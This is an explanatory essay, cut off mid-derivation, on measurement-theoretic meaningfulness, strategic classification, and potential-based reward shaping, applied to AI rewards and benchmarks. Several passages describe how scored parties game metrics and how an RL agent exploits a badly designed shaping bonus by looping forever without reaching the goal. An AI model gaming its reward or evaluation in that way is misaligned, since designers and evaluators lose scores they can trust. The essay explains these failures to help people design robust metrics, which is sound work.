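# Which reward and evaluation metrics survive changes an optimizer can make cheaply

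## When is a statement about a measurement meaningful?

Measurement theory studies how numbers represent properties of things, and which conclusions about the numbers also hold for the things themselves. Much of the theory deals with arbitrary choices, such as whether a surveyor records a field's length in metres or feet. Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same whichever unit the surveyor picks. A claim about fields that is true in metres but false in feet is therefore meaningless.

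Developers train AI systems to raise a numerical reward, rank them by their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), and write numerical thresholds into safety rules. Besides the problem of units, the party being scored can often change these numbers. A change is cheap if it uses resources worth less to that party than the higher score and leaves the substance as it was. The substance is whatever the metric's designers want to track, such as a finished task or an avoided harm. A metric survives a cheap change if its value stays the same.

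Measurement theorists developed their test for rulers and thermometers. Extending it to agents that benefit from particular readings is an inference from their work, not a result they established. The extension first requires their exact account of what makes a conclusion independent of an arbitrary choice.

### From things to numbers

For a long time, weighing was the accepted model of measurement. Robinson (1963), in *A Set-Theoretical Approach to Empirical Meaningfulness of Measurement Statements*, traces the modern theory to an 1887 essay by the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Helmholtz held that measuring requires a physical way of combining things that behaves like addition, as putting two stones in one pan of a balance does. The British physicist Norman Campbell made this the test of real measurement, which weight passed but hardness did not. Mineralogists rank talc as 1, ruby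 as 9 and diamond as 10, but Campbell quoted an engineering journal's estimate that the difference between ruby and diamond was probably at least as great as the difference between talc and ruby.

In the 1930s, Campbell sat on a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that asked whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, reported that the 19 members ended as divided as they began. To resolve the dispute, he proposed defining measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the useful question is which kind is being used.

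Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, gave this idea its mathematical form. Take a set of things and a relation among them, say a heap of stones and the relation "less heavy than", which a balance reveals. Take also the real numbers and the relation "less than". A numerical assignment *f* gives each stone a number so that the two relations match:

*a* is less heavy than *b* if and only if *f*(*a*) < *f*(*b*).

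Mathematicians call a structure-preserving map like this a homomorphism. Strictly, a scale consists of the things being measured and their relations, the numbers and their relations, and the map between them. All three matter because we can't identify a scale's type from the numbers alone, since 1, 2 and 3 might be weights, finishing places or bus routes.

Usually many maps work equally well. If the only relation is "less heavy than", any map that keeps the stones in order works, so 1, 2, 3 is no better than 1, 50, 51. If combining stones in a pan must also correspond to adding their numbers, nearly all of these maps are ruled out. In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder gave conditions under which the only remaining freedom is the choice of unit. An admissible transformation changes the numbers in a way that turns one adequate map into another, and the set of admissible transformations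 determines the scale type.

Stevens distinguished four types. The statements about temperature and weight in the table below follow examples that Suppes and Zinnes used.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | Meaningful statement | Statement that is not meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Football shirt numbers | These two players wear different numbers | This player's number is higher than that player's |
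| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Diamond is harder than ruby | Ruby exceeds talc by more than diamond exceeds ruby |
| Interval | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit; calendar dates | The mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February | Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's |
| Ratio | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, weight | Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen | Stendhal weighed 150 |

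Each scale type in the table allows only some of the transformations allowed by the type above it. A scale that allows fewer transformations gives more information about the things measured. Suppes and Zinnes added further types, including the absolute scale, which allows no change to the numbers. Counting is the standard example, because the number of people in a room doesn't depend on a choice of unit or zero.

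### The invariance test

Suppes and Zinnes defined a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every admissible transformation of the measurements in it. Suppes had proposed the same test a few years earlier in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959). The mathematician Fred Roberts later adopted it almost word for word. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* reproduces a passage in which Roberts credits Suppes and Zinnes with the definition and says it was already implicit in Stevens's treatment of transformations.

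To apply the test to temperature, suppose the maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the maximums are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15, so "Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are about 10.6 and 11.1, and the ratio is still 0.95. The change of zero cancels in each subtraction, and the change of unit cancels in the division.

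"Meaningless" is a harsh word for the statements that fail, because adding "in Fahrenheit" to the statement about 1.10 makes it clearly true or false. The statement then describes the weather relative to a scale that someone chose for convenience, and no meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit was the right choice.

The test applies to whole statements, so some statements that add interval-scale readings pass it and others fail. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is not meaningful to say that two days' maximum temperatures sum to more than a third day's. With readings of 1, 2 and 2 the claim is true, since 3 is more than 2, but lowering every reading by one degree makes it false, since 1 is not more than 1. Comparing January's mean temperature with February's also involves adding readings, but this comparison is meaningful. Replacing every reading *x* by *ax* + *b* changes each mean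 *m* to *am* + *b*, so the month with the higher mean stays the same.

Comparing means is not meaningful on an ordinal scale, which matters for any agent that has to act under uncertainty. Suppose someone ranks three outcomes from worst to best and scores them 0, 1.2 and 2. One option delivers the middle outcome for certain, and the other gives an even chance of the worst or the best. The certain option has the higher mean score, 1.2 against 1. Cubing the scores keeps their order, so the cubed scores represent the ranking just as well, but now the gamble has the higher mean, 4 against about 1.73.

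| Scores | Worst | Middle (certain) | Best | Mean of the gamble | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | Certain outcome |
| Cubed | 0 | 1.728 | 8 | 4 | Gamble |
| Multiplied by 3, plus 5 | 5 | 8.6 | 11 | 8 | Certain outcome |

A bare ranking does not determine whether the gamble is worth taking, so neither of the first two rows is the correct one. Anyone who computes a mean from the ranking decides the answer by choosing the scores. Settling the question takes more information about the outcomes, such as which gambles the person would accept in exchange for which certainties. Economists use such choices to construct cardinal utility, which Suppes and Zinnes list among the interval scales. An interval scale permits only changes of the kind shown in the table's last row, and these leave the verdict the same.

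### Symmetries of the thing measured

The definition so far is in terms of the numbers, but meaningfulness can also be defined in terms of the things being measured. In *Measurement*, the mathematical psychologists Louis Narens and R. Duncan Luce (1986) describe how scale type can be defined by the symmetries of the structure being measured. A symmetry, or automorphism, is a one-to-one rearrangement of the things that preserves every basic relation. Under this definition, a relation is meaningful if every symmetry preserves it, meaning that whenever it holds among some things, it also holds among the things that take their places.

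If every event in history were moved a century later, the order of events and the lengths of the gaps between them would stay the same, so the move is a symmetry. The statement "more time passed between *a* and *b* than between *c* and *d*" would, if true, stay true, but "the year of *b* is twice the year of *a*" would become false, since the years 1000 and 2000 would become 1100 and 2100.

Falmagne and Narens (1983) point out that this is close to Felix Klein's idea of invariance in geometry. In his Erlangen programme of 1872, Klein proposed to define each kind of geometry by a group of transformations and to study the properties those transformations leave unchanged. Sliding or turning a triangle preserves the lengths of its sides, so length belongs to the geometry of rigid motions. If enlargement is also allowed, lengths are no longer invariant, but angles and ratios of lengths still are.

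The two versions of meaningfulness are linked because every symmetry of the things measured yields an admissible change of the numbers. Giving each thing the number that belonged to its replacement under the symmetry produces another adequate scale. But when there are few things, some admissible changes may not come from any symmetry. If the things are just talc, ruby and diamond, and only their order must be preserved, the one symmetry leaves each mineral where it is. Every relation among the three therefore passes the symmetry test, even a comparison of gaps that cubing the scores would change. For a short ranked list, then, the numerical version detects problems that the symmetry version misses.

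### Does scale type limit statistics?

Stevens concluded from his classification that means belong with interval and ratio scales. The item at the median of a set stays there under any order-preserving change, but an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under linear changes. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) illustrate the problem this rule guards against. Suppose the scores on a mathematics test show only the order of the children's ability. Squaring the scores keeps that order, but boys may significantly outperform girls on the original scores and not on the squared ones. The finding would then depend on a choice of scale that the researcher probably never noticed making.

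Stevens did not insist on following the rule. He wrote that most scales in psychology are ordinal and, strictly speaking, should not be averaged, but that averaging them has a "kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He attributed the resulting error to how unequal the steps on the scale are.

The best-known attack is a comic story, Lord's (1953) *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells two-digit cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that all the numbers originally in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought have a mean of 50.3. The shortfall of 4 is a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplied by the square root of 1,600, which is 40, it gives a test ratio of 10.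 Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts the probability of so large a ratio in random sampling below one in a hundred, which implies that someone has tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels and cannot be added, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

Zand Scholten and Borsboom accept that the statistician's conclusion about the machine is sensible, and that the arithmetic behind it can therefore hardly be nonsense, but they deny that this refutes Stevens. Although shirt numbers are nominal as labels for players, the statistician is drawing a conclusion about the machine. For that purpose, the numbers measure how far the machine is biased towards low or high values, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that this bias lies on an interval scale. Stevens's own rule then permits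 taking a mean.

This reply seems right about the story, but it implies that scale type is not a fixed property of data, since the same cloth numbers are nominal for one question and interval for another. Two prominent critics of Stevens had already made this point. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) describes a raffle at a statisticians' reception, with tickets numbered in order of arrival. The winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which treats it as a label. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. One of the two critics, holding number 56, worked out that he had come too early, which uses only the order.

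Velleman and Wilkinson also object that the four types leave out common kinds of data. Percentages, which most AI benchmarks report, have a floor and a ceiling, so they cannot be shifted by an arbitrary amount, yet they are not simple counts. The two also cite the psychologist Norman Anderson's observation that the duration and the speed of a process are both legitimate quantities, although statistics on one can disagree with statistics on the other. For example, if one runner covers a kilometre in 2 minutes and a second kilometre in 6, and another runner takes 3.5 minutes for each, the other runner has the better mean time, 3.5 minutes against 4. But the first runner has the better mean speed, 20 kilometres an hour against about 17. Both scales have a natural zero and allow only a change of unit, so checking each for invariance does not reveal the disagreement, and someone has to decide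 whether time or speed matters.

Velleman and Wilkinson report the statistician John Tukey's complaint that, on a strict reading, small calibration errors would force analysts to treat a nearly perfect interval scale as a mere ranking and discard most of its information. Suppes and Zinnes offered a partial answer: define a scale that is an interval scale to within some margin, and restate claims about it with a matching margin. Even Velleman and Wilkinson keep a use for scale types. They advise analysts to follow the data first, then check whether the conclusion needs a kind of scale that those data could plausibly have.

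### A gap between the score and the attribute

Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, takes a middle position that depends on what the conclusion is about. A chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. Those whom Mayo-Wilson calls "libertarians" think measurement theory places no limits on statistics, and they correctly say that the two sets of responses differ. Their opponents, the "bureaucrats", refuse to average ordinal answers. The executive wants to learn about attitudes, or about who is likely to resign, and Mayo-Wilson thinks the bureaucrats are right that inferring this from the responses takes further assumptions. He calls the claim about the numbers a statistical hypothesis and the claim that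 reaches beyond the survey a research hypothesis.

Mayo-Wilson's main case is the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 critique of memory experiments. Two groups see five random letters and try to recall them after about 5 seconds and again after about 20. In the illustration, the probability of correct recall drops by about 0.25 in group A and by about 0.08 in group B. Group B could still be forgetting faster, even though its recall drops less. Suppose that recall depends on an underlying memory strength, and that the curve connecting the two flattens near the top, where group B is. Then a large loss of strength in group B barely lowers its recall. In Mayo-Wilson's figures, strength falls by 0.2 in group A and by 0.3 in group B.

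Loftus proved that the inference from recall to memory strength is valid if recall is a linear function of strength. Mayo-Wilson generalises this result using the version of the theory of meaningfulness that Adams, Fagot and Robinson gave in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics* (1965). The claim "Ada's height in inches is twice Boris's" mentions a scale, while "Ada is twice as tall as Boris" does not. A claim of the first kind implies its scale-free counterpart if the counterpart is meaningful and the scale is admissible for the attribute. This is because a meaningful claim has the same truth value on every admissible scale, so it is enough to show that it is true on one.

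These conditions are sufficient but, as Mayo-Wilson notes, not necessary. If every runner on one cross-country team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team's mean time must be lower, even though finishing places are not an admissible scale for time. A score also doesn't have to stand for something hidden. Recall rates could be worth studying for their own sake if they predicted performance on other memory tasks, but someone would have to show that they did.

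The same gap exists between a benchmark score and the ability it is meant to measure, which is one reason some researchers want a measurement theory for AI. Five extra points near the top of a test may not reflect the same gain in ability as five extra points in the middle.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Rewards come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and feedback. An agent is a system that observes its situation and acts, over and over. A policy is the rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, if need be by giving several actions a chance each. A reward is the number that the agent receives at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of action, usually with later rewards counting for less:

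*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

Because actions often have uncertain results, the usual way to compare policies is by their mean return. So, as in the example of the certain outcome and the gamble, a designer who knows only which outcomes are better than which, and makes up the numbers, has also made up the agent's attitude to risk. The true reward expresses what the designer wants. A proxy reward is the stand-in that training raises, such as the number of automated tests a program passes when the designer wants a program that works.

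## What changes when the thing being measured can respond?

A surveyor who switches from metres to feet changes the recorded length of a field but not the field. An engineer training an AI system can replace the reward function, for example by doubling every reward, which doubles every return and keeps all policies in the same order. A student who knows how an examiner awards marks can write answers to suit. These people change different things, and what needs checking afterwards also differs.

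| Who makes the change | What changes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The numbers that stand for things | Whether a statement about the things is still true |
| The designer | The reward function | Whether policies stay in the same order, or at least whether the best one is still best |
| The scored party | Its own behaviour or output | Whether the score stays the same when the substance does |

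Measurement theory studies changes the analyst makes to the scale. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied changes the designer makes to the scoring rule, such as potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward without changing which policy is best. The party being scored changes the thing being measured and leaves the scale and the scoring rule as they are.

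### A test for changes of behaviour

Imagine a basketball club that picks players by height and measures them with their shoes on. A player can gain 3 centimetres by wearing thick soles. To test the club's metric, sort everything that players might do into classes, so that two behaviours belong to the same class if they have the same substance. Here the substance is the player's height, so the same player barefoot, in trainers and in thick soles gives three behaviours in one class. A metric *M* survives if it is constant on each class:

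*M*(*a*) = *M*(*b*) whenever *a* and *b* have the same substance.

Height in shoes fails this test. Measuring players without shoes prevents them from gaining height through footwear, although they might still stand on tiptoe. A metric therefore survives a particular set of changes, and the changes that matter in practice are those easy enough to be worth making. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls the same property manipulation invariance in the context of safety audits of online platforms.

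If a club recorded every player's height as 190 centimetres, no shoes or posture could change the result, but the club would learn nothing about the players' heights. So besides staying the same under such changes, a metric must give different values to the classes its users need to tell apart. Statisticians call a quantity that fully meets both requirements a maximal invariant. It has the same value for two items exactly when an allowed change turns one into the other.

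*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives an example. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The paper divides tokens into content and "scaffolding", and allows any change in the model's preferences for scaffolding tokens. Such a change preserves the proportions among content tokens, so if one was twice as likely as another, it still is. If two sets of predictions have the same proportions among their content tokens, some such change turns one set into the other. These two properties make the proportions a maximal invariant. Most metrics don't need to distinguish so many cases. For example, a club that wants players over 190 centimetres only needs to know who is over that height.

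### Where the comparison with units fails

A change of shoes, like an admissible transformation, alters the number but not the thing that matters, and a sound conclusion shouldn't depend on it. But the two also differ in ways that affect what a test should require.

You can't tell from a metric's scale type whether people can game it. A change of unit applies to every object at once, so if Ana is 182 centimetres tall and Ben is 180, Ana is also taller in inches. But if Ben alone puts on thick soles and measures 183, he reverses the ranking. Length is on a ratio scale, and "Ana is taller than Ben" would be meaningful even on an ordinal scale, but neither fact prevents Ben from doing this.

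Anyone can undo a change of unit by converting back, but a student who has memorised leaked exam answers can't easily forget them. If two behaviours shared a class whenever someone could turn one into the other, it would be unclear how to classify pairs where the change works in only one direction. This is a reason to define the classes by substance, although someone then has to judge when the substance is the same.

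The scored party also wants a high score, so it makes changes that raise the score and avoids those that lower it. A metric can therefore be safe even if changes that leave the substance alone affect the score, as long as they can't raise the score of someone behaving honestly. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes metrics that come close to this. They estimate mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that manipulating a text cannot raise the true mutual information.

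The evaluator, however, has only an estimate. If that estimate is never wrong by more than ε, it could still be ε too low for the original text and ε too high for the manipulated one, so manipulation could raise the score by up to 2ε. The paper warns that ε may be large for manipulated texts unlike those used to build the estimator, and someone seeking a higher score has reason to try such texts.

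### What a higher score is worth

Changing behaviour takes money or effort, so how much people change depends on what they stand to gain. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, models this as a game. Its opening example is a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, and so considers the number of books when deciding whom to admit. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books. In the game, an evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then spend money or effort to alter their features. They do so only if what they gain from acceptance exceeds what they spend.

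Suppose an exam is scored in whole numbers with a pass mark of 70, and passing is worth 3 to every candidate. Candidates can buy extra points for 0.5 each through tricks that don't change their knowledge.

| Score without tricks | Points needed | Cost | Gain minus cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 5 | −2 | Stays at 60 and fails |
| 64 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Breaks even, so stays at 64 and fails |
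| 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Moves to 70 and passes |
| 69 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Moves to 70 and passes |
| 72 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Stays at 72 and passes |

Candidates who would have scored 64 break even by raising their score to 70, and those who would have scored 65 to 69 gain by it. They all stop at 70 because further points would take more effort and bring no benefit. Their scores therefore rise without any change in their knowledge, and the score no longer separates candidates who would have scored 65 from those who would have scored 70.

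The candidate at 60 could use the same tricks but has no reason to. If passing were worth 6, the break-even point would fall to 58 and she would use them too. A metric that has survived for years can therefore fail when the stakes rise, even if nobody invents a new trick.

The examiner can respond by raising the pass mark to 75. A candidate at 70 now needs five more points, which cost 2.5, and will use tricks to get them. A candidate at 69 needs six, which cost 3, and won't. The people who pass are then the ones who would have scored at least 70 without tricks. Their scores are still inflated, but the pass decisions are correct because the examiner predicted how many points candidates would add. However, candidates who would have scored between 70 and 74 without tricks now have to spend between 0.5 and 2.5 on them to get a pass they already deserved.

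Hardt and colleagues show that this kind of remedy works whenever costs are separable, which roughly means that each position has a price and moving costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books. Anyone willing to pay for acceptance can then move to the cheapest accepted position, so only that position's price matters. The evaluator therefore loses nothing by using a cut-off on price alone, and can efficiently find a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists think have no efficient solution.

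A shifted cut-off works only if the evaluator knows roughly what it costs to gain a point. If each point costs 0.25 instead of 0.5, a pass mark of 75 lets in everyone from 64 up. If each costs 1, candidates at 70, 71 and 72 fail although they know enough. Some error may be tolerable. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when their model of the spammers' costs was substantially wrong. But a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), notes that most models assume the evaluator knows people's costs. Most also assume that people know the rule. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

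Learning the costs by watching what people do is hard. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies health insurers in Medicare, a US public insurance programme that pays them according to the diagnoses they report. Reporting unjustified diagnoses is illegal but still costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

In an example from Chang and colleagues, one insurer reports a diagnosis for 10% of its patients when the true rate is 5%, and another reports it for about 14% when the true rate is 12%. The insurer with the lower reported rate inflates more. An auditor who doesn't know the true rates can't tell a fairly honest insurer with sick patients from a dishonest one with healthy patients. Chang and colleagues prove that such data can't determine how reluctant an insurer is to inflate its reports. The auditor can still rank insurers by their reluctance, using estimates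 of what each would have reported for the others' patients. This works only if the patients' recorded characteristics account for the real differences between them.

### Gaming and improvement

The exam's arithmetic would be the same if candidates earned their extra points by studying. A pass mark of 70 would then lead candidates who would have scored between 65 and 69 to learn enough to deserve a pass, and the examiner would have nothing to correct. Studying isn't gaming the exam, however little effort it takes, because it improves the knowledge the exam is meant to measure.

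Early work on strategic classification mostly treated every response as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask instead how an evaluator who sees only scores can encourage the right kind of effort. In their classroom example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the teacher counts only one of the scores, gaming that score raises the grade more than studying does. But if the grade is the sum of the two, an hour of studying adds 4 points and an hour of either kind of gaming adds 3. When scores rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice as long as each score carries between a third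 and two-thirds of the weight.

The scheme fails if studying raises scores too little. Suppose an hour of it adds only 1 point to each score. The student can replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 20 minutes left over. No rule that rewards higher scores can make studying worthwhile in that case. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no such substitution exists, some rule can. They also prove that if some rule that never penalizes higher scores can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

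An evaluator could prevent gaming with a rule that behaviour cannot affect, but this would also remove any incentive to improve. A basketball club that records everyone's height as 190 cm is an extreme case. More ordinarily, an exam score that ignores everything students could fake might also ignore much of what they learn.

### Telling them apart takes causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher knows that studying produces knowledge and cheating doesn't, but an evaluator may not know which kinds of effort produce real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. They have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but they have gamed the rule if skill leads people to contribute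 and contributing doesn't build skill. The company would see a correlation between skill and contributions in either case.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule *f* encourages as a difference between two averages:

*I*(*f*) = average of the true outcome after people respond to *f* − average of the true outcome before.

Miller and colleagues classify the rule as encouraging improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Whether people improve thus depends on what their changes cause, and they prove that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without solving a causal discovery problem.

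The proof assumes a method that finds such a rule whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise. Suppose two variables, such as contributions and skill, are known to be directly linked, but not which causes which. To find out, we can give the method an artificial problem in which people can change their contributions freely but can't directly change anything else, and ask for a rule that raises skill. If contributions cause skill, a suitable rule exists, provided that some change to a cause can raise its effect on average. If skill causes contributions, no rule can work and the method must report failure. Repeating this test for each link therefore gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

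Correlations alone generally can't settle those directions, so settling them takes other evidence, such as experiments. Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se". Designing good incentives requires causal inference, which is often difficult but not impossible.

An evaluator who tries to avoid the problem by dropping every feature that doesn't cause the outcome can discard useful incentives. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule uses only an effect of the outcome and still encourages improvement, because people find it easier to change that effect together with a cause than alone. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) discuss a more familiar example in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*. Recommendation letters result from research ability and don't produce it, but a student who wants better letters may get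 them by becoming a better researcher.

Yan and colleagues also show how an evaluator could learn the causal graph by announcing a series of scoring rules and observing how the population changes after each. For one family of cost functions, this takes as many rounds as there are variables. The method assumes that the people being scored already know the causal graph and respond to each rule as well as they can.

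Stricter rules can also change which kind of effort people choose. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people can manipulate their score, improve or do nothing. Improving takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates these choices sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't, and more people improve because manipulation is less likely to get them over it. In the exam, by contrast, candidates could only buy tricks, so raising the mark only made deserving candidates buy them. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a harder case, where some way of gaming is at least as efficient as any way of improving. Earlier work had found that a rule could not encourage improvement in this case, but the paper reports that an evaluator can encourage it over the long run by using a classifier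 with several levels and moving people up and down between them.

Using only causal features has a clearer advantage when accuracy is the goal. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank predicting whether applicants will repay a loan. Income might affect repayment directly, while education might predict it only because both depend on social background. A rule that ignores education is unaffected when applicants change their education, but it loses the information education gives about background. Góis and colleagues prove that if the bank fits the best possible rule to old data using only causal features, its prediction loss stays below a fixed bound after applicants respond, and that there is no such bound if it uses all the features.

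Under stronger assumptions, a rule based on causes makes no errors once applicants have responded. The assumptions are that hidden factors can change the outcome only when the causal features fall within a limited range, and that applicants have large enough budgets for changing their features to leave that range. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that these are limitations, and they tested the theory mostly on simulated data. In the simulations, the best rule put less weight on the non-causal feature as applicants' budgets grew, and eventually put none on it. When budgets were small, it was still worth using a feature that applicants could game, because few of them could change it enough to matter.

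## Which additions to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often have a good reason to change the reward. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. If the dog gets a treat only for bringing them, it may never get one, because it is unlikely to do the whole task by chance. A trainer can start by rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Psychologists call this shaping, and reinforcement learning researchers use the word for extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal.

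A dog trainer can stop rewarding the early steps once the dog has learned them, but an agent usually keeps collecting its extra rewards throughout training, so it learns to maximise the original reward and the extras together. The policy with the highest total may then differ from the best policy under the original reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found that essentially only one kind of extra reward can never cause this.

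### A bonus for going in circles

Suppose an agent starts at A, from which it can only move to B. From B it can return to A or enter the goal G, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode (one run of the task). All other moves give zero reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight from A to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

To help the agent find G, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move from A to B. Going straight to the goal is now worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But an agent that keeps returning to A collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth

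1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

Potential-based shaping avoids this by charging for leaving B as well as paying for reaching it. Each state *s* (each situation the agent can be in) has a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and every move from *s* to *s*′ earns an extra

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

With Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0, the move from A to B earns 0.9 and either move out of B earns −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and a full lap earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Going straight to the goal earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6, the same as with no bonus.

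| Reward | Finish at once | One extra lap, then finish | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 2.92 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 for each move from A to B | 4.6 | 4.73 | 5.26 |
| Potential, with Φ(B) = 1 | 3.6 | 2.92 | 0 |
| Potential without the factor γ, with Φ(B) = 10 | 4.6 | 4.73 | 5.26 |

The last row shows why the formula needs γ, which Parr notes people sometimes leave out. Without it, entering B earns 10 and leaving B loses 10, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 9. Each lap then has a net gain of 1, exactly as with the original bonus. With Φ(B) = 1, the net gain would be only 0.1 a lap and finishing would still be best, so a designer could make this mistake for a long time without noticing.

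### Why the extras cancel

Take any path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*_T. The extra rewards along it, with their discounts, add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears with a plus sign when the agent arrives at *s*₁ and with a minus sign when it leaves. The same goes for every state in the middle of the path. Only the two ends remain:

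γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

A detour or an extra lap only adds terms that cancel, so neither can raise the total. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first of the two remaining terms shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose where it starts. This holds for every path, so it also holds for the mean when the path is random.

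The shaped and original rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a presentation of the theorem, that this keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal. This matters because training rarely finds the exact best policy.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop may each earn shaping reward, correcting the common misstatement that a loop never yields any. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with potential −0.5 earns 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005 at every step. Discounted over an endless run, that comes to 0.5. But every other policy that starts there also collects a total of 0.5 from shaping, so the shaping reward gives standing still no advantage.

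Shaping subtracts the same amount from every return that begins in a given state, but that amount can differ between states. It therefore preserves the ranking of policies but can change the ranking of starting states. In the example, starting at B is worth 4 under the original reward and starting at A is worth 3.6. Under the shaped reward, B is worth 3 and A is still worth 3.6, so A now ranks above B.

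### Why no other addition is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition without the potential form makes the wrong policy best in some environment. They proved this by constructing such an environment.

Consider an end state where all rewards stop, and two ways of getting there from *s*: directly, or through another state *s*′. The extras on the longer route exceed those on the direct one by

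Δ = *F*(*s*, *s*′) + γ*F*(*s*′, end) − *F*(*s*, end).

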